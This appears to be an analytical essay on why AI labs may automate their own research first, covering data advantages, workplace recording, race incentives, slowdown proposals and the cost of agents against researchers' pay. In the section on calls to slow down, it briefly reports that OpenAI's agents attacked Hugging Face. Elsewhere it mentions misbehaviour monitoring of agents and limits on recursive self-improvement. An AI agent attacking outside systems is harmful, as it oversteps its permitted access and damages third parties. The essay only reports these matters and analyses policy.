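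The most detailed evidence concerns test tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test based on 41 real bugs from the company's experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours to days to solve. Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of the 41. The test also includes six tasks that require a model to rediscover bad behaviour or faulty training environments that OpenAI found in real experiments, with no hint about what to look for. An outside company could invent similar bugs but would have to guess which ones slow down frontier research.

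Companies can also use everyday requests as tests. OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks and found that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also says that using Astra internally shaped the safeguards in the public version, which include a system that monitors for misbehaviour, based on the one OpenAI uses for its own staff.

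Researchers correct AI agents often enough for the corrections to be useful. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its researchers' agents had succeeded and how often a person had intervened. Over about six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI therefore already has software that can identify the sessions in which a researcher corrected an agent.

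*AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration*, an essay on how labs might speed up their research, proposes that they train models to imitate the recorded actions of their own researchers. It is unknown whether OpenAI trains models on its staff's sessions. Its short description of Astra's training data mentions "diverse datasets" but does not mention them. However, OpenAI does build some cybersecurity safety environments from records of real use, so it already knows how to turn such records into practice tasks.

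### Recording employees at work

Meta has publicly gone further than other AI companies in recording its own employees' work. In April 2026 it told its American employees that it would record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and take occasional screenshots. Meta said that agents need real examples of how people use computers, according to Fox News' *Meta tracks workers to train AI agents*.

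Meta's programme to collect data from its own staff was aimed at basic computer use rather than research. Mathur (2026), in *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*, quotes an internal announcement that AI models already "excel at research and technical skills like coding" but have trouble with dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. Almost every office worker uses these, so the data would help automate other desk jobs at least as much as AI research.

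The recording lasted about two months. Employees couldn't opt out at first, and more than 1,800 eventually signed a petition against it. In June, an engineer discovered that people across the company could open the collected data, which included private conversations, and Meta suspended the programme. It was still suspended in September.

Accounts conflict on what Meta did with the data. According to NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI*, which draws on a Business Insider report, a manager said in July that the company had not used the data to train its latest models. The same month, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told staff that the data had been more useful than expected.

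SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, also told its employees in August that it would train Grok on their data, according to *Don't Forget, You Have No Privacy at Work*. SpaceX builds rockets and satellites, so much of this data may be unrelated to AI research.

American companies that record their employees' work generally only have to inform them, while European rules are much stricter, according to TechRadar's *Meta is logging employees’ keystrokes and screenshots to train AI agents*. An AI company that wanted to record a law firm's work would need the firm's agreement and, for confidential files, probably its clients' as well.

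### Buying other people's expertise

For most other occupations, AI companies pay outsiders such as doctors, lawyers and bankers to write tasks for models and grade the answers. Typical rates are $20 to $200 an hour, according to a *60 Minutes* report cited in Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026). Mercor, which recruits such experts, lists $60 to $180 an hour for finance and $70 to $120 for machine learning.

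Suppose a finance expert takes ten hours to write a task and a second expert takes five hours to check it. At Mercor's rates, the task costs between $900 and $2,700. A thousand such tasks cost roughly $1 million to $3 million, which a frontier lab can easily afford.

The amount of work involved is also large. Mercor says it pays its experts more than $2 million a day. If the average rate is $100 an hour, this buys 20,000 hours, or a full day's work from 2,500 people. Frontier labs employ similar numbers of researchers, although Mercor's experts are spread over many fields. Scale AI's platform Outlier has more than 900,000 outside contributors, according to the privacy organisation noyb, whose complaints against the company are covered in Centrum.cz's *Trénují umělou inteligenci, ale někdo sleduje i je*. On some projects Outlier takes a screenshot about once a minute, so Scale AI can record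 how people work as well as what they hand in.

The market for AI tutors is moving towards specialists. When xAI dismissed at least 500 AI tutors in September 2025, it said it no longer needed most of its generalists and would hire specialists faster. Mercor's listing for machine learning experts suggests that AI companies want more expertise than their own staff supply, even in machine learning.

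Hired experts mostly write tasks for models, and these tasks may leave out the confusion of real work. AI companies have therefore started to buy records from real workplaces. In January, OpenAI was reportedly asking contractors to upload presentations and spreadsheets from past jobs, according to News Ghana's *Meta to Track Employee Keystrokes and Mouse Clicks for AI Training*.

Entire archives are also for sale. Spirit Airlines closed in May 2026 and left behind about 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages. IBTimes UK's *Companies Are Selling Employees' Private Slack Messages and Emails to Train AI* reports that Google offered $10 million for the airline's internal data, less than two cents a message. More than 120 American lawmakers have urged Google and Spirit to protect former employees' privacy. Google says it isn't seeking personal information and that a third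 party would remove or disguise it.

Micro1, a data company, later bid $12.5 million for the same archive and plans to spend $1 billion on company data within a year. Its revenue chief said that a company's other data is worth less without its chat messages, customer records or emails. Gartner, a research firm, expects worldwide spending on data for AI to rise from under $1 billion in 2025 to about $6.5 billion in 2027.

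An airline's archive can show an AI agent how an employee handled a complaint, but not what would have happened if the employee had answered differently. An AI lab can rerun an experiment. An archive also contains no examples of people correcting the newest model, because the employees whose work it records never worked with that model.

AI companies also have trouble checking the experts who grade a model's work in other fields. If two lawyers disagree about a contract clause, the company's engineers can't tell which is right and may have to pay a third. Customers can help. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, tested Astra before its release and praised the way it points out unsupported assumptions. OpenAI published this praise in a product announcement, so it is poor evidence of how good the model is at law, but it does show that a specialist company can give feedback on a model before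 the public gets it.

### Small numbers and unwritten reasons

A frontier lab can often match a change in its code to the score that change produced. Its advantage has to come from this link between records and results, because other occupations generate far more records. A lab has thousands of researchers, while occupations such as accounting, nursing and customer service employ millions of people. If 3,000 researchers each wrote 100 messages every working day, they would need about eight years to write as many as Spirit's employees left behind.

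Each lab also sees only its own experiments, whereas a firm that sells accounting software may handle the books of thousands of businesses. Two labs may use compute on the same bad idea because neither tells the other that the idea failed. In 12 of the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers mentioned competitive advantage as a reason for companies to keep research-capable models to themselves, and the same motive applies to experiment logs.

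Even complete logs would leave out much of what researchers know. The files of the sparse attention project show which versions the team tested, but probably not why it chose sparse attention over the other ideas on the list, because the team may have made that choice in a conversation. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* uses the term "dark matter" for the parts of a large project that don't fit into any category of task. Its central argument is that nobody really knows how to train a model for research taste or for coming up with ideas.

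METR's maintainers were much faster than outside contractors on its internal tasks, probably in part because they knew things about the code that weren't written down. But other jobs, such as nursing and office management, also depend on a great deal of unwritten knowledge.

Agents may lead researchers to write down more of what they know. To delegate a task, a researcher has to explain what she wants, and the explanation stays in the transcript. OpenAI reports that attendance fell in 2026 at the office hours several teams held for researchers with failing experiments, and that one team has stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal help channels have also declined. When a researcher takes such a problem to an agent instead of a colleague, the company gets a record of the question, the attempted solutions and often the outcome.

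AI research also has a large public record of papers, code and trained models. Three of the five tests that OpenAI uses to measure Astra's ability to improve AI can be built largely from public material. They involve speeding up the training of a small language model, improving open models, and solving 72 problems based on public machine learning competitions. The other two require OpenAI's own bugs and hardware.

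Few professions outside programming and mathematics have a comparable record, so this record gives AI research an advantage over law and medicine that doesn't depend on what any company knows about itself.

### How long the advantage might last

For tasks that an expert can write down and grade, AI companies' inside knowledge of their own work is probably only a temporary advantage. Frontier labs can easily afford outside experts, and companies are quickly spending more on data from other workplaces. The advantage may still matter if AI research is automated within a few years, before the same methods have been applied to hundreds of other occupations.

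AI companies' ability to learn immediately from each new model is likely to last longer. Every model fails in different ways from the one before, so last year's corrections and purchased tasks become less useful. A lab's staff find the new faults in their first days with a model, often before it is released. AI companies could get similar feedback from other industries by letting workers there test unreleased models, but they would need an agreement with each employer, and some employers will want to keep their files private.

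Automation could also weaken this advantage. As agents make fewer mistakes in routine work, researchers will correct them less often, and more of the remaining corrections will concern plans and project choices. These corrections are harder to turn into training tasks because plans and project choices can't be scored quickly.

AI companies also employ many ordinary software engineers, who can correct agents and report faults as quickly as researchers can. So inside knowledge is a reason to expect AI research to be automated before law or finance, but it gives AI research little or no lead over programming.

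## Why do AI companies want to automate their own research first?

An AI company that automates accounting has one more product to sell. If it automates AI research, all its later models could be better, including the one that does the accounting. AI companies therefore have a reason to work harder on automating their own research than on automating most other jobs, but that doesn't mean they will succeed at it sooner.

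### Goals, forecasts and results

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced internal goals of building an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, though he said the company might totally fail. In September 2026, OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. It defines a research intern as a system that works under human direction and can do clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

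The definition has no minimum success rate, so OpenAI can meet it with an intern that fails most long tasks. In October, the company estimated that its agents independently completed 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

OpenAI now describes the 2028 goal more cautiously. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, write that by March 2028 AI systems may do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its own researchers (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). OpenAI's September report describes an automated researcher that works under human supervision. In November the company added that its reports on recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI speeds up the development of later AI, don't mean that it intends to pursue the full version. OpenAI's declared aim is therefore to automate much, but not all, of the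 work.

Hyperdimensional calls automated research a public milestone for every frontier lab, but the other labs have been less specific. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al.) reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, predicted in 2025 that an automated AI researcher was "a few years away". Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that full recursive self-improvement isn't inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta had begun to see its AI systems improve themselves, though slowly. Elon Musk, whose company xAI created Grok, has said AI research is unlikely to slow down, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

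Some newer companies exist mainly to automate AI research and engineering. Recursive Superintelligence, whose founders include the AI researcher Richard Socher, wants to build AI that improves itself. Ricursive Intelligence, founded by Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, uses AI to design the chips that later AI will run on.

News reports often mix up what a company wants, what it expects and what it has measured.

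| Statement | Kind |
|---|---|
| OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Goal |
| AI may do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by then | Forecast |
| An automated AI researcher is a few years away (Hassabis, 2025) | Forecast |
| OpenAI's agents complete 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks alone | Result, estimated by OpenAI |
| Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025 | Result, but for code rather than research |

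A company's goal is good evidence of where it puts its effort, but not of when it will succeed. The forecasts come from people whose companies benefit if investors believe them.

### What a lab gains from faster research

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has estimated that with people doing the research, a lab's methods become about four times as efficient each year, according to Hyperdimensional. At that rate, a lab whose methods are six months ahead of a rival's needs half as much compute to train an equally good model. It can use the spare compute to train a larger model or run more experiments, or it can lower its prices. More efficient methods benefit everything the lab sells, whereas an agent trained to do payroll mostly improves payroll.

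The lead may also grow, because a better model can do better research. A hospital that automates its billing saves money but gets no better at automating. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* takes this argument furthest, claiming that every lab serious about winning is trying to automate AI research, and that automating anything else is pointless for now except to earn or raise money. Teachers and novelists would then notice little automation for years, then a lot at once when the labs turned to their work.

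How far a lead can grow depends on experiment compute, because extra researchers are of limited use if they have to wait for chips. Economists often describe this with a formula. Let R be the amount of research effort, from people and agents, and C the amount of experiment compute, both set to 1 today. If the two matter equally, the speed of research is

speed = (½R^(−a) + ½C^(−a))^(−1/a), where a = (1 − σ)/σ

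The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Nobody has a good estimate of it for AI research. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* cites an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. With σ = 0.7 and no additional compute, ten times as much research effort makes research 2.4 times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it 3.7 times as fast. Even unlimited effort makes it only about five times as fast, though there is no ceiling if σ is 1 or more.

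A ceiling of five would rule out an explosion of progress with a fixed stock of chips, but a lab would still badly want to do research 2.4 times as fast as its closest rival.

### A race between two labs

Altman and Pachocki write that the incentives of commercial and national competition are "hard to escape". A simple model shows why. Two labs share a market worth 100, and each can automate its research as fast as possible or hold back. If only one automates, it takes 30 from the other. Each lab that automates also costs both labs 10 each, because an accident there could bring lawsuits and strict regulation for the whole industry. The first number in each cell is lab A's payoff, and the second is lab B's.

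| | B holds back | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 50, 50 | 10, 70 |
| A automates | 70, 10 | 30, 30 |

If B holds back, A gets 70 by automating and 50 by holding back. If B automates, A gets 30 by automating and 10 by holding back. Automating is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both automate and get 30 each, although each would have got 50 if both had held back.

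Suppose a lab takes g from its rival by automating alone, and each lab loses h when either one automates. Under several assumptions, a lab does better by automating whenever g is greater than h.

- Automation has to produce a lead that lasts. If experiment compute limits progress, or rivals copy new methods within weeks, g may be smaller than h. Labs do worry about copying. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants measures against unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a rival's model.
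- The labs have to escape most of the harm. An accident that cost the public 1,000 wouldn't change their choice unless courts or governments made them pay for it. If liability raised h from 10 to 40, holding back would be better for both.
- The labs can't make a binding agreement. If each could check what the other was doing, they could agree to hold back and get 50 each. They might manage this even without a contract if they expected to face the same choice every few months, since each could punish the other for cheating. But research takes place in private, so cheating is hard to see.

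An agreement is harder to reach with more than two labs, because any lab left out can take the lead. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic said it would support a pause only if several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in several countries, agreed to stop under the same conditions.

The model explains why a lab would automate its research, but not why it would do so before automating other work. A lab would start with research only if a lead there were worth more than what it could earn by using the same engineers and chips elsewhere.

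### Automated researchers for safety

Companies also say that they need automated researchers to make AI safe. Altman and Pachocki argue that alignment is a hard research problem, and that to make fast progress on it, their researchers will need AI systems to test ideas and find mistakes. OpenAI adds that an automated AI researcher can also do safety research.

The possibility of speeding up alignment research is a much stronger reason to automate AI research than to automate other work, such as accounting. But it only justifies moving fast if safety research speeds up at least as much as capability research, and progress in safety is harder to measure. OpenAI says it can't assume safety will keep pace and doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

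Pachocki has also made a more urgent version of the argument, saying that the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is "the need to build defensive systems" (quoted in Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Kahn calls this circular, because the proposed protection against powerful AI is more powerful AI. The argument makes more sense if somebody else is going to build dangerous systems anyway, but then it depends on the leading labs racing each other, since they would have less need for a quick defence if they could all slow down together.

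A lab that cared only about safety could use its AI agents for alignment work and leave capability research to people. No frontier lab has announced such a plan, which suggests safety is not the only motive.

### Is most of the value elsewhere?

Epoch AI's essay makes the main economic objection. Labour productivity in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Research funded by private firms contributed about 0.2 percentage points of this, and publicly funded research roughly another 0.2. Together, they accounted for only about a fifth of the growth. Most of the rest came from more equipment and buildings, better management, and learning on the job.

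Epoch AI estimates that 10% more labour across the economy would raise output by about 6%, while 10% more research would raise it by a little over 1%. American employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Much of the benefit of research goes to other firms and their customers, which further reduces the incentive to pay for it. Epoch AI concludes that AI labs would earn more by automating ordinary office tasks than by building AI systems that do brilliant research.

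The labs seem to agree that most of the money is in work other than AI research. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic has advertised a total addressable market of $30 trillion, the revenue it could earn if it won every possible customer. Companies spend far less than that on AI research.

However, Epoch AI's figures are averages for the whole economy, and they measure what research is worth to society. A company competing for the lead can also gain by taking revenue from its rivals. Suppose customers spend $200 billion a year on AI models, with 50% going to the best model and 30% to the second best. The company in second place could gain $40 billion a year by overtaking the leader, even if total spending stayed the same. The leader would lose as much, so society might gain little. Economists call taking revenue from rivals in this way business stealing, and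 it can lead companies to spend more on research than the research is worth to society.

Automating research first may also be the fastest way for a lab to reach the larger market for office work, if better research soon produces a model that can do most of that work. This argument is weaker if progress is slow, because a lab that spent ten years on an automated researcher would probably lose its customers to a rival with a good accounting agent.

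Epoch AI also argues that research jobs are too varied to be among the first that AI fully automates, but this argument is about how difficult the work is, not how valuable it is.

### Customers compete for the same chips

Agents that do research run on the same kinds of chips as agents that work for customers. In October 2026 OpenAI's median researcher used agents worth about $2,400 a day at the prices the company charges outside developers. Those agents would cost OpenAI much less than that if it had spare chips. But if every chip is in use and customers are waiting, the company gives up about $2,400 in revenue a day for the median researcher.

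OpenAI also asked its research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that 101 people responded. The respondents didn't have to give anything up, and people who use a tool all day may overrate it. Still, the answers suggest that researchers would let agents use a large share of the chips that now run their experiments.

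The labs have to automate a great deal of other work to raise money, because revenue from customers pays for chips and persuades investors to pay for more. OpenAI's plan has three main goals. The automated researcher comes first, followed by faster economic growth and a personal AI system for everyone. So the claim that labs automate other work only to raise money is too strong, or at least impossible to check from outside.

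### Racing while asking to slow down

Several heads of AI companies have called for slower progress, which seems to conflict with the incentive to race. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote in September that companies must slow the pace at which they make models more capable. He gave two reasons. AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He proposed three steps:

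1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law would get in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

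Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. That step doesn't limit any lab's speed, but it makes cheating easier to detect, which the two labs in the model would need before they could both hold back. A lab that would never slow down alone can sincerely want everyone to slow down together. Calls for a slowdown are therefore compatible with a strong incentive to automate, and don't show that any lab has stopped trying to automate its research.

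Governments have been less willing to accept a slowdown. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected one and that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. Musk thought companies might withhold new capabilities from the public while continuing their research. They would still have the same incentive to automate that research, because a lab can use an unreleased model for its own work.

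Karpf supports slowing the race but doesn't trust the industry to regulate itself. He points out that when Amodei wrote his essay, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead has more to gain from a general slowdown than one trying to catch up. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage.

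Amodei (2026) went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a generally slower pace at the frontier. The speed limits would directly restrict the automation of AI research. He also admitted that a leading company speeds up the whole field, but still called a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable".

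Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators. But Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that labs haven't given these evaluators as much access as employees have, partly to protect their intellectual property. Protecting the secrets that give a lab its lead makes it harder for outsiders to check that the lab is holding back.

Limits on one kind of research may also just move the work elsewhere. In August, OpenAI restricted where its staff could run Astra, and the compute that its reinforcement learning projects used on models of that class fell by 59.2% in a week. Researchers used more compute on other models, which made up for about 85% of the fall.

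### Effort and order

AI labs can automate a harder job first if they put enough effort into it. Suppose automating accounting takes 3 units of work and automating AI research takes 10. If labs put 1 unit a year into accounting and 5 into research, they automate research after two years and accounting after three, although research is more than three times as hard. But if research takes 40 units, automating it takes eight years, and accounting is automated first.

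Effort also doesn't lead to steady progress on every problem. A drug that stopped Alzheimer's disease would earn its maker a fortune, but after decades of work the best drugs only slow the decline a little.

Results within OpenAI show the same limit. Its agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Improving that code would save the company money on every answer it sells, so a lack of motive probably doesn't explain the difference. The two kinds of task probably differ in difficulty, and researchers may also give the agents harder cases of one than of the other.

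OpenAI would benefit even more from agents that supply the main ideas for a new model. According to Infobae, OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, one pretraining researcher credited the company's coding agent with key insights, and another said his own idea worked well only after the agent suggested a change. Researchers in later-stage training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

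Labs' incentives are a good reason to expect AI research to be automated before other work of similar difficulty, such as data analysis in an insurance company, because labs will put more people and chips into automating it. They give little reason to expect AI research to be automated before much easier work. The same is true of ordinary programming, because a lab that wants better research agents has to make them better programmers first.

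## Does it pay to replace AI researchers with computing power?

OpenAI paid its employees an average of about $1.5 million each in shares in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Is Paying Employees More Than Any Major Tech Startup in History*, which republishes a Wall Street Journal report. When people cost this much, even an agent that is expensive to run can be worth using. High pay is a reason to expect companies to automate AI research early, while agents still cost too much for most other work.

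### What researchers earn

The $1.5 million is an average over all of OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees, not only its researchers, and it doesn't include salaries. A typical employee may get much less. If 400 people received $10 million each, the other 3,600 would average about $560,000.

Salaries are lower and vary less. Inc. Russia reports the salaries that OpenAI disclosed to the American government when it hired foreign specialists. Researchers earn $245,000 to $685,000 and software engineers $170,000 to $490,000, before bonuses and shares.

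The offers that made headlines in 2025 were far larger. Meta offered some executives and researchers at rival companies hundreds of millions of dollars, and in rare cases $1 billion. It hired more than 20 people from OpenAI, which then gave some of its research and engineering staff one-time bonuses, a few of them worth millions. These offers went to few people, so they are a poor guide to how much automating an ordinary researcher's work would save.

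The table converts several packages into hourly costs, assuming 2,000 working hours a year.

| Package | Per year | Per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest researcher salary | $245,000 | $123 |
| Highest researcher salary | $685,000 | $343 |
| Highest salary plus average shares | $2.2 million | $1,093 |
| Exceptional offer (assumed: $200 million over four years) | $50 million | $25,000 |

Paying a researcher in shares uses none of a lab's cash, but it leaves the existing owners with a smaller part of the company. A lab that replaces a researcher with agents saves mostly shares, and it needs cash or chips to run the agents. If the lab is short of both, the replacement is a worse deal than it looks from the researcher's total pay.

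OpenAI's share-based pay came to about $6 billion in 2025. Epoch AI has estimated that the company spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and training. Pay including shares was therefore substantial compared with compute, but cash pay was much smaller, since salaries averaging $350,000 would come to only $1.4 billion. The balance has probably moved towards compute since then, because OpenAI says its available compute has grown significantly. Labs don't regularly publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running agents, and Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring them to report it.

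### What an agent's attempt is worth

Suppose that a task takes a researcher T hours and that she costs w dollars an hour, so the task costs wT without an agent. If an agent tries first, the lab pays c for the attempt, and the researcher spends r hours checking the result. The attempt succeeds with probability p. If it fails, she does the whole task herself. The agent is worth using if

c + wr + (1 − p)wT ≤ wT

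so the most that the lab should pay for an attempt is

c = w(pT − r)

Suppose a researcher costs $500 an hour, or $1 million a year, and gives an AI agent a task that would take her six hours. She spends one hour checking the result, and the agent succeeds 35% of the time, which is OpenAI's estimate for tasks of four to eight hours. On average, the attempt saves her 2.1 hours of work before subtracting the hour of checking, so it is worth spending up to $550 on computing power. For someone who costs $30 an hour, the limit for the same task would be $33. These figures are illustrative, and the limit changes quickly with the checking time.

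| Checking time | Limit at $500 an hour | Limit at $30 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | $800 | $48 |
| 1 hour | $550 | $33 |
| 2 hours | $50 | $3 |
| 3 hours | Not worth using | Not worth using |

If checking takes three hours, the agent wastes the researcher's time even if it costs nothing to run. Higher pay doesn't change this, because it raises the cost of checking and the value of the time saved by the same proportion. An agent is worth using only if it succeeds in more than r/T of its attempts, which is one in six for a six-hour task with one hour of checking.

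The formula also assumes that the researcher notices every failure. Suppose she misses 5% of them, and each one she misses wastes $10,000 of experiment compute. The average loss is then 0.65 × 0.05 × $10,000 = $325 per attempt, and the limit falls from $550 to $225. But a failed attempt may leave usable code, which would raise the limit.

Under a related rule in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025), a machine should take over a research task only if it gets at least as much done per dollar as a person. An agent that costs $50 an hour can therefore replace a $500-an-hour researcher even if it works only a tenth as fast. To replace someone who costs $30 an hour, it would have to work about 1.7 times as fast.

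Pay therefore affects the order of automation only while agents are fairly expensive. At $100 per attempt, the agent in the example is worth using for the researcher's task but not for the $30-an-hour worker's, while at $5 it is worth using for both. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* cites an index in which the price of a million tokens fell from over $2 in June 2026 to 99 cents in early September. If the cost of an attempt also halved every three months, it would fall from $550 to $33 in about a year, so the head start that high pay gives AI research would last about that long. It would last longer if agents used more tokens per task, as they tend to on harder tasks.

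For some work, computing power is already very cheap. One Useful Thing's *The twilight of the chatbots* describes a test by Epoch AI in which Claude Opus 4.7 worked alone for 14 hours and built a software package that would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The tokens cost $251, which is between $0.37 and $3.10 per hour of human work, assuming a 40-hour week. Almost every employer in a rich country pays more than that. The figure excludes the cost of checking the package and of failed attempts, but at this price a programmer's salary hardly affects whether the agent is worth trying.

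### What OpenAI's researchers use

OpenAI has published how much its researchers use coding agents, valued at the prices that it charges outside developers.

| 2026 | Median researcher, per day | 90th percentile, per day |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-August | Over $600 | Over $7,000 |
| September | About $1,500 | About $11,000 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 |

The median quadrupled in about two months, which fits Emberson's finding in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

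Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 a year, about what a well-paid researcher earns. The heaviest tenth of users are on course for at least $5.75 million a year each, more than all but a few researchers earn.

OpenAI also measures agents' running time in eight-hour workdays. By October, agents were running for 5.7 workdays per researcher per day, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Dividing $2,400 by 5.7 eight-hour workdays gives about $53 per agent-hour. The real average is probably higher, because $2,400 is the median and the heaviest users spend far more.

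These are list prices, and The Rundown AI points out that they don't show what OpenAI pays to run the agents. List prices normally include a profit, and the real cost also depends on whether customers are waiting to use the chips.

High usage doesn't prove that the agents are worth the money either. A researcher who doesn't pay for tokens has little reason to stop using them while they still help at all, even if the help is worth less than the tokens cost. Uber, for example, encouraged its staff to use as many tokens as possible, spent its annual AI budget in four months and then set limits, according to ITPro. Accenture told employees to stop using AI for basic tasks, such as turning PDF files into slides.

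OpenAI's survey comes closer to measuring the agents' value. The median respondent would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to keep the agents for three months. If a team of ten gave up four people, and output depended only on the number of people, the remaining six would each have to be 1.67 times as productive with agents as without them to make up the loss.

At $1 million a year each, four people cost $1 million for three months. Agents for the other six, at $2,400 each per working day, cost about $900,000. So the median answer implies that the agents are worth roughly what an outside customer would pay for them at list prices. The comparison is rough because the question was hypothetical.

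Infobae reports that in another internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. This is more direct evidence that agents can replace an extra engineer, though the sample is tiny. It doesn't show that they could replace the researcher who directs them.

### Experiments need chips whoever designs them

So far the comparison has been between a researcher's pay and the cost of inference compute. Experiments also need compute, whether the ideas come from agents or people, and using more agents may increase that need because they produce more ideas to test.

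*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the two uses of compute and models only the compute that runs AI labour. In this model, better technology lets a lab get more research work out of each chip and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. The model assumes that the tasks depend on each other, so extra agents are of limited use while people still have to do some of them.

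Economists can estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiment compute, σ, from how labs divide their spending. Let K be the amount of experiment compute, L the number of researchers, w their pay and v the price of compute. If a lab keeps its costs as low as possible,

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/v) + a constant

If researchers' pay doubles relative to the price of compute, a lab uses 2^σ times as much compute per researcher, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two. If σ is above 1, the lab spends a larger share of its budget on compute when compute gets relatively cheaper, and economists call the two inputs substitutes. If σ is below 1, compute's share falls, and the inputs are called complements. An early model, *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), assumed that σ is exactly 1, which keeps the shares constant.

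In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and got contradictory results. The estimate was 2.58 when they measured compute as the amount of calculation, but −0.10 when they measured it as the number of experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its largest models. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

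The table shows what different values would mean. The last column assumes that research effort and experiment compute matter equally today, and that a lab gets ten times as much effort from agents but no more experiment compute.

| σ | Compute per researcher if relative pay doubles | Speed of research with ten times the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (amount of calculation) | 6.0 times | 4.6 times |
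| 0.89 (same, with compute prices calculated differently) | 1.9 times | 2.9 times |
| 0 (number of large experiments) | No change | No change |

The two main estimates differ because calculation became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay while the largest models grew even faster. Suppose a dollar buys ten times as much calculation as before, but the largest model needs a hundred times as much. A full-size experiment then costs ten times more. Labs used far more calculation per researcher as its price fell, which looks as if they were substituting computing power for researchers. But if computing power is measured in full-size experiments, its price rose faster than wages and labs kept paying for it, which looks as if they need both.

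Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They didn't know how much compute the companies used for experiments, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the ratio of experiment compute to training compute constant, and this ratio is their measure of the number of large experiments. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Their headcounts also include staff who don't do research.

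The data end before agents did much of the work, so the estimates describe how labs combined people with experiments, not how well agents replace people. Still, whether replacing people pays depends partly on σ. If σ is close to zero, a lab with plenty of agents but no extra compute for experiments saves on salaries but makes no faster progress. If σ is well above 1, agents can make up for scarce chips, for instance by designing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones.

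### Lawyers, call centres and the cost of a bad experiment

Like AI researchers, senior lawyers and investment bankers can cost $500 an hour, and the formula gives the same limit of $550 for their tasks if the success rate and checking time are the same. High pay is therefore a reason to expect AI research to be automated before bookkeeping, but not before corporate law, or before software engineering at AI labs, where engineers' and researchers' salary ranges overlap.

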